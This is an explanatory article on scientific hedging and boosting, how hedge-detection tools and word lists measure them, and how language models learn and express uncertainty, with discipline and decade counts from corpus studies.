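# Scientific hedging conventions in training text and how language models express uncertainty

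## Hedges, boosters and how a language model learns them

Hedging, in linguistics, is the practice of stating something with less than full commitment. Scientists do it constantly: they write that a result "suggests" a cause, or that a treatment "may" work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to write from human text, science included, and they hedge as well. Take one finding written three ways:

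- The drug lowers blood pressure.
- The drug may lower blood pressure.
- The drug clearly lowers blood pressure.

The philosopher van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that anyone who makes a plain statement signals, by default, that they know it to be true. One test is the reply "How do you know?", which is a fair challenge to "The drug lowers blood pressure" but not to "The drug lowers blood pressure, I think", because the second speaker never claimed to know. Another test is to admit ignorance first. "I don't know, but the drug lowers blood pressure" sounds like a contradiction, and "I don't know, but the drug may lower blood pressure" doesn't. On this account, a hedge suspends the signal of knowledge. Some philosophers dispute that the tests show this much, though any reader can see that the hedged statements are weaker.

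The boosted version expresses more conviction. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models voice uncertainty, notes that speakers who commit strongly face more scrutiny if the claim turns out wrong. Text without hedges also conveys confidence, so a chatbot that answers in bare sentences sounds as if it knows the answer even without boosters.

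Five terms cover most of what follows from here.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic modality | The part of language that marks how sure a speaker is that a statement is true | "must" in "The drug must be working" |
| Hedge | A word or phrase that withholds full commitment to a statement | "The drug **may** lower blood pressure" |
| Booster | A word or phrase that asserts a statement with conviction | "The drug **clearly** lowers blood pressure" |
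| Evidential marker | An expression that gives the source of the information | "**According to the trial**, the drug lowers blood pressure" |
| Factive verb | A verb that takes the truth of what follows for granted | "Doctors **realise** that the drug lowers blood pressure" |

Boosters and factive verbs both sound certain, but a booster asserts certainty, whereas a factive verb presupposes it. For example, "Doctors do not realise that the drug lowers blood pressure" still implies that it does. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) groups both as "strengtheners" in a typology of such expressions, built to study how language models respond to them. Evidential markers can strengthen or weaken a claim, since a named journal lends it more weight than "I heard". The term "epistemic marker" covers any hedge, booster or statement of source that signals how far to trust a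 claim. "Stance" is broader and includes a writer's whole expressed commitment, attitude and presence in a text.

### From fuzzy categories to negotiation with readers

The study of hedges began with an interest in categories with blurred edges, rather than in doubt. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, explored such categories by drawing on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, who had asked people to rank birds by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. People produced a fairly clear order, with robins at the top, followed by eagles, then chickens and ducks, then penguins, and with bats barely counting as birds. If being a bird were a simple yes-or-no matter, they should have balked at the task or answered at random.

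Lakoff described this with fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. On an illustrative scale for American men, a man who is 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3, one who is 5'11" to degree 0.8, and one who is 6'3" to degree 1. The phrase "sort of" raises the low and middle values and sharply lowers the highest ones, so "a penguin is sort of a bird" is true or nearly so, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false. Lakoff gave the name "hedges" to "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy".

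Lakoff gave this definition with an admittedly incomplete list of about seventy hedges. The list includes "technically", "strictly speaking" and even "very", but not "may" or "probably". People who count hedges in research articles today mostly count words that are not on the list.

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied how doctors talked to each other in a large pediatric intensive-care unit, where much of the uncertainty was about the medicine itself. They divided hedges into two types, approximators and shields. Approximators change the content of a statement. For example, if a child's temperature is 38.2, "about 38 degrees" is true but "38 degrees" is not. Shields keep the content the same but change how committed the speaker is to it. A plausibility shield, such as "I think" or "probably", marks the speaker's own uncertainty, and an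 attribution shield, such as "according to her mother", assigns responsibility for the claim to someone else. *Hedged testimony*, a philosophical paper on hedged statements as a source of belief, cites Prince for a rate of one such hedge every fifteen seconds in some settings.

The split is clear in theory but hard to apply to real sentences. Varttala's *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse* (2001) collects the objections, chiefly that both families can serve the same purpose. "The drug is somewhat effective" might describe a small effect, or it might be a cautious author's attempt to avoid contradiction. Anyone who builds a list of hedges still has to decide how to handle the split, because "about 40 patients" in a methods section doesn't indicate whether the author believes the findings. Zhou and colleagues excluded approximators from their tests because trivia questions have discrete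 answers.

The linguist Ken Hyland shifted attention from the sentence to its readers. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) defines a hedge as any item that shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a proposition or a desire not to express that commitment categorically. The second half is important because it covers writers who are sure of a claim but hedge anyway. They have reason to do so, because a claim in a research article becomes knowledge only when other researchers accept it, and a categorical assertion leaves those researchers no room to judge it. "We suggest that" presents the claim as one possible position and lets colleagues decide whether to accept it.

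In this view, writers hedge to negotiate with their readers, so how they hedge depends on who is reading. Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, examined 56 papers from eight disciplines, interviewed academics, and found that the use of both hedges and boosters varied widely by discipline. Hedging also varies by genre. Textbook authors mostly organize facts that their field already accepts, and hedges were almost three times as common in articles as in textbooks from the same three disciplines.

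### What one hedge can do

A writer who puts "These results may indicate that the drug damages the liver" in an article could have at least four reasons for using "may."

The most obvious reason to write that a drug "may damage the liver" is doubt about whether it does. Another is precision. The author may be entirely confident that the trial established that damage is possible, and "may" states exactly that; without it, the sentence would be false. Varttala connects this use to the neglected half of Lakoff's definition, which covers hedges that make things less fuzzy.

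Writers also hedge to protect themselves. A small sample or a doubtful measurement could embarrass them later, and a hedge limits the damage. Hyland finds that they often do this with impersonal wording, such as "it seems that" or "the data suggest", which distances them somewhat from the claim. Another motive is politeness. If a respected colleague has published the opposite, "may" avoids saying flatly that the colleague is wrong. Research on conversation surveyed by Ulmer and colleagues shows that people hedge more towards someone of higher status and when the consequences under discussion are serious.

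Habit influences both hedging and confident wording. A mechanical engineer whom Hyland interviewed described hedging formulas as "just conventional ways of expressing inference". A sociologist described the opposite habit of keeping a strong, committed voice even when uncertain. Writers may therefore hedge claims they hardly doubt or state uncertain ones with confidence.

A hedging rate, whether it counts hedges per fixed number of words or the share of answers with at least one hedge, does not separate a doubtful author from a tactful one. Hyland concedes that even a trained linguist who reads the whole article often cannot find a single motive for a given hedge. Software does no better. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that computational research has not treated performed hesitancy and genuine marking of doubt as separate categories.

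Even a word like "might" is an unreliable sign of hedging. If someone asks "Might the drug harm the liver?" and is told "Yes, it might", the reply answers the question outright and, by van Elswyk's tests, is not a hedge. A program that counts hedges by searching for "might" would still count it. A hedging rate is therefore best read as a measure of wording, and treating it as a measure of doubt requires separate evidence about what the writer knew.

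### Pretraining and post-training

A language model learns these conventions from text alone. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large text collection. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "suggest" often follows "These results" in journal articles, training makes the model more likely to predict "suggest" after "These results", especially when the surrounding text looks like a journal article. This happens whether or not the claim is true, because the penalty measures only how well the model predicts the text.

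Hedges in training text still give some guidance about doubt. Authors do hedge more where the evidence is thin, so a model that learns which topics attract "may" learns something true about which questions are open. But it learns the authors' doubt, which is different from its own ignorance. For example, an obscure chemical constant might appear only twice in the training text, and every handbook might state it flatly. The model may recall the constant badly, but it has only seen it stated without hedges. With a famous open question, by contrast, the model can recall very well what researchers think and reproduce their hedges faithfully.

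Zhou and colleagues suggest that models mimic the language in their training text, partly because phrases like "I'm sure" are more common in the questions on a large forum site than in the answers. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) trace stated confidence back to pretraining and post-training examples separately. They conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

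Post-training turns the pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant through example answers, preference judgements and reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs with high scores). This stage can overwrite conventions that the model picked up earlier. Reward models, the scoring systems that stand in for human preferences, may be one cause. Ulmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models scored plain statements higher than boosted ones and gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases.

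In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) directly compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow instructions. They recorded the multiple-choice answer to which each model assigned the highest probability, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct. This stated probability is a form of verbalized confidence, the certainty a model expresses in its output as a number or in words. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

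| Benchmark | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 90.4% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 64.1% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 91.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 70.8% | 75.9% | 46.8% | 91.1% |

The base model's confidence was just under 50% on all three benchmarks, and the tuned model's was just over 90%. Accuracy differed between benchmarks by about 14 points or more. Tuning seems to have raised confidence overall, largely regardless of how hard the questions were. The new confidence level happened to be closer to actual accuracy than the old one on ARC-Easy, but further from it on MMLU.

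I would not read too much into these figures. They are averages, so they could hide some ability to tell easy questions from hard ones within a benchmark. They also concern numbers that a model gives on request, which may behave differently from a "may" in running prose. Not every model ended up overconfident. Qwen2.5-7B also stated higher confidence after tuning, but its average confidence stayed below its accuracy on each benchmark.

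### Four claims to test

The idea that scientific convention shapes how models express uncertainty breaks down into four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Genres of human writing differ in their hedging. A genre is a type of text with a recognised purpose and conventions, such as the research article or the forum answer. Counting hedges can confirm or refute this difference, provided that every count uses the same list and the list includes the hedges each genre uses. A list drawn from journal articles will miss many of the hedges in forum answers.

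It is much harder to show that training text carries those differences into models. Ulmer and colleagues found that the most common markers in public text collections also tend to be the most common in commercial models' answers, but they could not tell whether those models had trained on the collections. Ordinary English usage might produce the same match. A convincing test has to change the training text, or at least compare the same model before and after a known stage of training.

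A model's hedging changes with register, the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal academic prose or casual chat. Experimenters can test this by holding a question fixed and varying only the wording or setting around it. Ulmer and colleagues did something close to this by asking six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions under different social roles, though social rank is not quite the same as register. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers, or not at all. Models playing a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

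That change is independent of the model's accuracy. Without this claim, the others would describe a harmless difference in style or even a virtue, because a model that makes more mistakes in a formal setting should hedge more there. The experimenter therefore has to score the same answers for correctness rather than assume that accuracy stays constant. GPT-3 got 42% of one set of trivia questions right when Zhou and colleagues began its answers with "I'm certain it's", and 56% when they began them with "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

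Two standards also apply to hedges. Linguistic calibration is the match between the certainty a model's words convey and how often the model is right. Faithful expression is the match between that certainty and the model's intrinsic confidence, which researchers estimate from its token probabilities or from how often its repeated answers agree. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, without hedging, is faithful but badly calibrated.

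## Detecting hedges and boosters in text

To test any of these claims, a researcher first has to find the hedges. The researcher can search the text for words on a list of hedges, train a detector on sentences that people have labelled, or ask a language model to mark the hedges.

A word list suits very large collections because it takes very little compute and anyone can repeat the count exactly. It works badly for words that hedge only in some sentences. A trained detector handles these words better because it uses the surrounding context, but only on text that resembles its training sentences. A language model can apply whatever definition the researcher writes, which makes it useful for mixed material such as journal articles and forum answers. However, its errors are harder to predict, and someone has to check them. A sensible compromise is to run a word list over everything and carefully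 label a sample to measure the list's errors.

### Word lists

The choice of words can vary greatly between lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) applied a short list to the explanations that four language models gave when they judged personal disputes from a Reddit forum. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) applied a much longer list to 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction.

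| Type of hedge | Short list (12 entries) | CHI list (57 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs | could, may, might | could, may, might |
| Other verbs | appear-, seem- (with any ending) | some forms of appear, assume, believe, estimate, indicate, seem, suggest, suppose, tend |
| Adjectives | uncertain, unclear | plausible, possible, probable, suggestive, uncertain, unclear |
| Adverbs of likelihood | likely, maybe, perhaps, possibly, probably | apparently, arguably, likely, perhaps, possibly, potentially, presumably, probably |
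| Adverbs of amount, degree or frequency | none | approximately, around, fairly, generally, largely, mostly, often, partly, quite, rather, relatively, roughly, somewhat, typically, usually |

The booster lists differ just as much. The short list has seven entries, all adverbs such as "clearly" and "definitely". The CHI list has 41, including "show", "major" and "key", so the "key" in "press the key" counts as a booster.

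A list also needs matching rules. Kosch and colleagues match whole words exactly, so "believes" counts but "believed", which is not on the list, doesn't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow any ending on two entries, which captures "seemingly" but also "appearance", as in "the appearance of a rash". Both studies ignore capital letters, so the month in "May 2024" counts as a hedge.

Negation can reverse a marker's meaning, as in "not clearly", so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva discard a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. This filter wrongly discards the hedge in "The drug does not cure and may harm", because "not" comes three words before "may". It also wrongly keeps the booster in "The drug did not lower blood pressure clearly", because "not" comes four words before "clearly". The CHI study has no such filter, so it counts "prove" in "The data do not prove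 it" as a booster.

The next step is to correct for length. The median CHI paper grew from 2,704 words in 1982 to 10,973 in 2026, so authors with unchanged habits would have used about four times as many hedges per paper. Dividing by length removes this effect:

hedging rate = (number of hedges ÷ number of words) × 100

Kosch and colleagues multiply by 10,000 instead, which changes only the unit. The definition of a word matters a little more. They leave out numerals, whereas the short-list study counts anything between two spaces as a word. Very short texts are a bigger problem, since a single hedge in a ten-word answer gives a rate of 10 per 100 words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore drop explanations of fewer than 20 words.

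Researchers have to remove text that the authors did not write before counting anything. CHI papers carry a copyright notice and running headers, which made up 0.26% of the words in 2019 but 3.81% in 1985. When Kosch and colleagues left this boilerplate in, stock phrasing falsely appeared to decline.

The researcher should also read some of the matches, because a word that looks like a hedge may not be used as one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read 200 random uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which were common in the moral explanations, and found no true hedges. About two thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", so they took the words off the list.

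Even a well-chosen list of cues picks up many sentences that express no uncertainty. For *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025), Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues collected 975 sentences from research articles, 880 of them by searching for listed cues. Human annotators found uncertainty in only 434, so at least half of the sentences with a listed cue expressed none by the annotators' definition.

### One paragraph counted twice

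Here is an invented paragraph of 60 words in the style of a medical journal:

> This trial suggests that the drug lowers blood pressure in older adults. Patients generally tolerated it well, and the dose response indicates a direct effect on the arteries. The drug may also protect the kidneys, although the mechanism remains unclear. Blood pressure fell within 14 days, which clearly shows a fast response, and a longer trial is now under way.

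The two lists, each with its own rules, give these results:

| | Short list | CHI list |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | may, unclear | suggests, generally, indicates, may, unclear |
| Words | 60 | 59 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Boosters | clearly | clearly, shows |

The CHI list gives a rate about two and a half times as high. Nearly all of the gap comes from "suggests", "generally" and "indicates". Without them, the CHI rate would be 3.4, and the tiny remaining difference comes from the numeral "14".

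Of these words, "suggests" is the clearest hedge, because scientists use it to stop short of a firm conclusion. "Indicates" is less clear, since some readers of the paragraph above will take it as a cautious inference and others as a report of what the evidence established. "Generally" means here that most patients tolerated the drug, and the author may be entirely sure of that. Like most of the adverbs in the last row of the list table, it resembles the approximators that Prince and colleagues separated from expressions of doubt.

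Neither rate is simply correct, but the short list is a poor choice for studying scientific convention. It was built for moral explanations and published with a warning that its exclusions may not carry over to other subjects. If a model revised "This trial suggests a benefit" to "This trial may show a benefit", the short list would register a new hedge, although the claim is about as cautious as before. The CHI list, in contrast, can miss hedges in casual text. It lacks "maybe", so "Maybe it's the drug" scores zero.

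Researchers can limit how much disputed words distort their results by fixing the word list before they see any results and publishing the count for each word. They should then repeat the main comparison, leaving out one disputed word at a time. If a difference between two groups of texts disappears when they leave out "suggests", it reflects the use of that word rather than hedging in general.

### Cues and scope in annotated corpora

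A detector that uses context needs examples to learn from. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) provides more than 20,000 biomedical sentences in which linguists marked each hedge's cue, the word or phrase that hedges, and its scope, the part of the sentence that the cue makes uncertain. One radiology report describes a baby with "possible pyelonephritis with elevated fever" (pyelonephritis is a kidney infection). The cue is "possible" and the scope is "possible pyelonephritis". The fever is outside the scope because the doctor reports it as a fact.

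The annotators marked the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope. In "most likely reflects airways disease", the cue is only "likely". A whole phrase counts as a cue when none of its words would hedge alone, as with "raises the question of". They marked stacked hedges separately, so "may indicate early reactive airways disease" has two cues, and the scope of "indicate" sits inside the scope of "may". Negative words can also form a hedge, as when a doctor says a finding "cannot be completely excluded", meaning that it is possible.

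The scope of a hedge matters in chatbot answers too. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which may date from 1913", the answer is firm and "may" applies only to the date. Counting hedges would mark the whole answer as hedged.

Two annotators worked independently, and a chief annotator settled their disagreements. The usual measure of agreement here is the F-score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that were marked.

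F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F-scores in the table below range from 0 to 100 and measure how well one annotator's cues match the other's, which are taken as correct.

| Text | Documents | Sentences | Sentences with a hedge | Agreement on hedge cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 1,954 | 6,383 | 13.4% | 84.0 |
| Abstracts | 1,273 | 11,871 | 17.7% | 79.1 |
| Full papers | 9 | 2,670 | 19.4% | 77.6 |

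Trained linguists with written guidelines disagreed fairly often about what counted as a hedge cue, and more so in scientific papers than in hospital reports. Cue words are hard to label partly because few of them hedge every time. "Appear" is a hedge in "appears to be effective" but not in a sentence about fly larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings. "Or" was a hedge 98% of the time in radiology reports, typically because the doctor could not decide between two diagnoses, but less than 9% of the time in scientific abstracts. A detector trained on the radiology reports would therefore mislabel many uses of "or" in the abstracts as hedges.

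Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) ran a hedge detection competition with 23 teams, described in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*. The biology detectors were trained on 14,541 BioScope sentences and tested on 5,003 new ones, 790 of which contained a hedge. The Wikipedia part had 11,111 training sentences and 9,634 test sentences. Its cues were "weasel words", which make a vague claim sound important or well supported, as in "some people claim".

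The best team at identifying uncertain biology sentences reached an F-score of 86.4. The best scores on the harder tasks were 81.3 for finding the exact cues and 57.3 for finding exact cues together with their exact scopes. The marking for scopes was strict, as a single misplaced boundary made the whole answer wrong. The two BioScope annotators reached only 62.5 against each other on exact hedge scopes in full papers. Those were different papers, so the comparison is rough, but the best detector may not have been far behind the human annotators.

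Detection was much harder on Wikipedia. The best sentence-level F-score was 60.2, from a detector that found only about half of the uncertain sentences. Farkas and colleagues suggest that biologists hedge in fairly regular patterns, whereas weasel words come in many forms. A detector trained on journal articles may therefore work poorly on forum posts.

### Language models as coders

The competition predates modern language models. Ningrum and colleagues recount that detectors built on BERT and similar pretrained networks later set new records on BioScope. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published scores on BioScope or the CoNLL-2010 test, so the evidence about language models as coders comes from other material.

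GPT-4o detected hedges less accurately than a small trained model in one study, though the models tested are now old. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, used 63 spoken retellings of a Road Runner cartoon, full of hedges such as "kind of" and "or something". A small BERT model that they trained on these labelled retellings reached an F-score of 90.8. GPT-4o reached 53.6 when it had to list the hedges from an instruction and a random example, and 71.2 when the prompt contained three hand-made examples. The second score fell to 61.6 when GPT-4o had to tag every word instead of listing the hedges.

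Ningrum and colleagues also used an older method, building a system of 89 hand-made patterns with extra checks for phrases that cancel a doubt, such as "confirm hypothesis". It classified 80.8% of their 975 sentences correctly, more than the models they compared it with, which included GPT-4. Answering "no uncertainty" every time would have scored 55%.

Precision and recall are more informative than the F-score for judging a measured hedging rate, because the number of hedges a coder reports, divided by the true number, equals recall divided by precision. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o had a recall of 84.8% and a precision of 61.3%, so it would report about 38% too many hedges. More than half of the false alarms that Paige and colleagues examined were hesitation sounds such as "uh". A coder that counts these sounds as hedges would make casual speech look more hedged than formal prose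 even if the two were equally hedged.

Liu and Cohan (2026) got far better results in a newer check, reported in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They split model answers into sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, extract the epistemic marker from each. On 300 samples they labelled by hand, its precision was 0.97 and its recall was 1.0. By the same arithmetic, it would overcount by only about 3%.

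Liu and Cohan's task was easier, however, because they had told the models that wrote the answers to use at most one marker per sentence, and they discarded sentences with more. The samples therefore contained few, if any, stacked hedges, which are a common source of trouble in scientific prose. The coder had perfect recall on 300 samples, but even if every sample had contained a marker, it could still be missing about one in a hundred overall.

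Before using a model to label hedges and boosters, researchers should have two people independently label a sample that includes every genre or register they plan to compare. They should measure the model's precision and recall separately for each one, because errors that affect only one genre, such as forum posts, distort the comparison more than errors that are equally common in all of them.

Raw agreement between the two people is a misleading figure, since most words are not hedges. In the cartoon retellings, hedges made up about 4% of the words, so a coder who marked nothing would agree with the correct labels on almost 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

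κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A coder who marks nothing would get a kappa of 0. The actual second coder, who labelled about a tenth of the retellings, reached 0.985. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item belongs to one category. Two reviewers who checked rewritten disputes for van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed on 94% of them, but their kappa was slightly below zero because both had approved almost everything. Reporting both percent agreement and kappa is safest.

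High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, either. When Paige and colleagues examined 100 apparent errors by their BERT model, 34 were mistakes in the human labels. Correcting such mistakes raised the model's F-score from 90.8 to 92.5. It is therefore worth checking disagreements between a model and the human labels before counting them as model errors.

A second model can act as another coder, preferably one from a different company than the model whose text is being studied. Models may favour their own style, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly excluded the model that had rewritten the disputes in their study from the panel that judged them. Two models can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

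### Sentences to plant in the test

Planted sentences offer a cheap further check. The researcher writes sentences with known answers, mixes them in with the real text and looks at how the coder labels them. The same set can go in again whenever the prompt or the model changes. Good candidates are the cases that word lists get wrong:

| Planted sentence | Short list | CHI list | Hedges by the writer |
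|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors may enter after noon. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The old label said "may cause nausea", and the new one says "causes nausea". | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I'm not 100% sure the drug works. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The shadow may indicate pneumonia. | 1 | 2 | 2 cues, 1 hedged claim |
| Nobody knows whether the drug works in children. | 0 | 0 | depends on the definition |

In the sentence about visitors, "may" gives permission. Guidelines and ethics statements often use the word this way, so matching words against a list of hedges could make these texts look cautious when they are only stating rules.

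A hedge inside a quotation may express the doubt of the person quoted rather than the writer's. Kosch and colleagues count these hedges, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva also keep them because quotations were rare in their material. Scientific papers often report what other people suspected, so the system that Ningrum and colleagues built labels each uncertain sentence by whether the doubt comes from the paper's authors, an earlier study or both. Studies of how models summarise papers need this distinction because a summary can keep every hedge and still attribute the doubt to the wrong people.

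"Not 100% sure" contains no word from either hedge list. The error could be worse with a list that includes "sure" as a booster, because without a negation filter this expression of doubt would count as confidence.

When a sentence stacks hedges, as in "may indicate", the researcher has to choose whether to count each hedge or the whole sentence. The BioScope annotators would mark "may" and "indicate" separately, whereas a study that reports the share of hedged answers would count the sentence once. Either choice is defensible, but a coder that switches between them will produce differences in the counts that are not in the text.

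The last sentence is the hardest to classify. It expresses doubt about the drug, but the writer states that nobody knows. Under a strict definition, it contains no hedge, because the writer is fully committed to the statement. Ningrum and colleagues would count it, since their definition covers any explicit lack of knowledge, and their examples include "remains unexplained". They also point out that authors express uncertainty through a study's limitations or conflicting findings, often without the usual cue words. The instructions to human and model coders need to cover such cases, preferably with an example of each.

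## Measuring how hedging varies by discipline, genre and decade

To judge whether a language model hedges like a scientist, a researcher needs to know how much scientists hedge. Linguists have counted hedges for decades, mostly in samples small enough to check by hand. The rate they find varies with the discipline, the year, the part of the article and, to an inconvenient degree, the list of words counted as hedges.

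### Eight disciplines

In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland reports counts from 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines. Academics in each discipline named leading journals, and Hyland drew the articles at random from current issues. Software searched them for 320 words and phrases that can mark hedges, boosters and other features, such as questions to the reader. Hyland then examined every match in context, and a colleague double-checked a sample.

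The articles had 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words on average, so a hedge came roughly every 69 words. The rates by discipline, per 1,000 words, were:

| Discipline | Hedges | Boosters | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
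| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Hyland calls the first four fields "soft" and the other four "hard". The soft fields average 17.8 hedges per 1,000 words, about 1.7 times the hard fields' 10.3, and they use about 1.6 times as many boosters. Hyland writes that the soft fields use about two and a half times as many hedges and boosters combined, but the rates in the table don't support that. The pattern also doesn't hold for every field, since biologists hedge almost as much as sociologists and physicists use more boosters than sociologists do.

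Philosophers use the most boosters and the second most hedges. A low hedging rate therefore doesn't imply a high booster rate, and a study that counts only hedges or only boosters will miss part of a field's style.

Hyland attributes the gap to how much writers can take for granted. Physicists and engineers often write for people who work on the same problems, know the procedures and can tell whether they were applied properly. Sociologists and philosophers have less control over variables and fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim, so they have to leave more room for disagreement. They also have to put their own credibility behind an argument, which would explain the extra boosters. "You have to be seen to believe what you say," a philosopher told Hyland. Scientists preferred to keep themselves out of their writing. A biologist said that colleagues discourage people from nailing "their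 colours to the mast" because those who do may not get published.

The same preference affects which hedges the soft and hard fields use. A sociologist might write "I think this would be a mistake", whereas an electronic engineer writes that deviations "may have been caused by" noise. Counts based on phrases such as "I think" and "we suspect" will therefore be higher in the soft fields, and counts based on modal verbs will narrow the gap.

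Hyland's account fits the interviews, but the counts can't confirm it because the corpus has no measure of how strong the evidence was in each article. Sociologists may hedge more because of convention, weaker evidence or both. Hedges may also serve different purposes in different fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) reviews a study by Lenardič and Fišer (2021) of adverbs such as "possibly" in Slovenian doctoral theses. Social scientists and humanities scholars more often used them to express doubt about their findings, while natural scientists more often used them to describe what they were studying.

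### Five decades of research articles

Hyland and Jiang (2016), in *Change of attitude?*, looked at how these habits change. They collected 360 articles from 1965, 1985 and 2015, with 30 for each of four disciplines in each year. All came from journals that ranked in the top five of their field in 2015. The two researchers searched for 140 markers and read every match. Their rates per 10,000 words were:

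| Discipline | Hedges 1965 | Hedges 1985 | Hedges 2015 | Boosters 1965 | Boosters 1985 | Boosters 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied linguistics | 201.1 | 169.4 | 128.6 | 107.7 | 79.7 | 67.0 |
| Sociology | 187.8 | 148.2 | 148.7 | 88.8 | 62.7 | 57.3 |
| Electrical engineering | 117.5 | 122.5 | 126.4 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 95.0 |
| Biology | 130.2 | 132.9 | 148.4 | 76.3 | 51.9 | 51.7 |

(The separate rates are safer to use than the paper's totals for all stance markers, some of which don't add up. For applied linguistics in 1965, the four component rates sum to 445.1, but the printed total is 351.2.)

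In 1965 the applied linguists hedged 1.7 times as often as the engineers. By 2015 the highest hedging rate was only 1.2 times the lowest. The applied linguists and sociologists were hedging less, and the biologists and engineers slightly more. Over the same period, the ratio between the highest and lowest booster rates rose from 1.4 to 1.8.

In 2015, biologists used 148.4 hedges and 51.7 boosters per 10,000 words, or 2.9 hedges for every booster. Electrical engineers used 126.4 and 95.0, or 1.3 hedges for every booster. The two hedging rates are within 20% of each other, but the engineers used nearly twice as many boosters. Counting hedges alone would therefore reveal little about whether a model writes differently about the two subjects.

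The engineering figure needs some caution, though, because electronic engineers in Hyland's earlier corpus used only 32 boosters per 10,000 words, about a third of the rates that Hyland and Jiang found. The two corpora agree much better for sociology. The choice of journals may explain the gap in engineering. One of Hyland and Jiang's engineering examples is a promise to "prove this conjecture", followed by a theorem. In a mathematical paper, "prove" simply describes the work, so a journal full of theorems will have a high booster rate even if its authors write modestly.

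The choice of hedges and boosters also changed. In applied linguistics and sociology, the combined rate of "may" and "would" fell by almost half, while "suggest" and "likely" became more common. Counting only modal verbs would therefore overstate the fall in hedging. "Must", as in "this must be the cause", was the most frequent booster in both fields in 1965 and 1985 but had dropped out of the top 20 by 2015, while "show", "demonstrate" and "find" became more common.

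Yang and Guo (2025), in *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, repeated the exercise with 240 articles from four other disciplines. They used a list of over 200 markers and also checked each match by hand. Their rates, again per 10,000 words, were:

| Discipline | Hedges 1960 | Hedges 1990 | Hedges 2020 | Boosters 1960 | Boosters 1990 | Boosters 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
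| Education | 143.8 | 125.2 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 58.6 | 43.9 |
| History | 132.6 | 114.2 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 76.2 | 58.6 |
| Mechanical engineering | 126.7 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 |
| Physics | 117.9 | 78.5 | 70.6 | 89.9 | 82.9 | 84.0 |

Hedging fell by 36% to 40% in all four disciplines in this corpus, but at different times. Most of the fall came before 1990 in physics and mechanical engineering, and after 1990 in education and history. Boosters fell by about a third in education and history but barely changed in physics and mechanical engineering. As a result, the disciplines differed more in boosters than in hedges by 2020, when the highest booster rate was 2.1 times the lowest, compared with 1.2 times for hedges. By then, physicists and mechanical engineers used more boosters than hedges.

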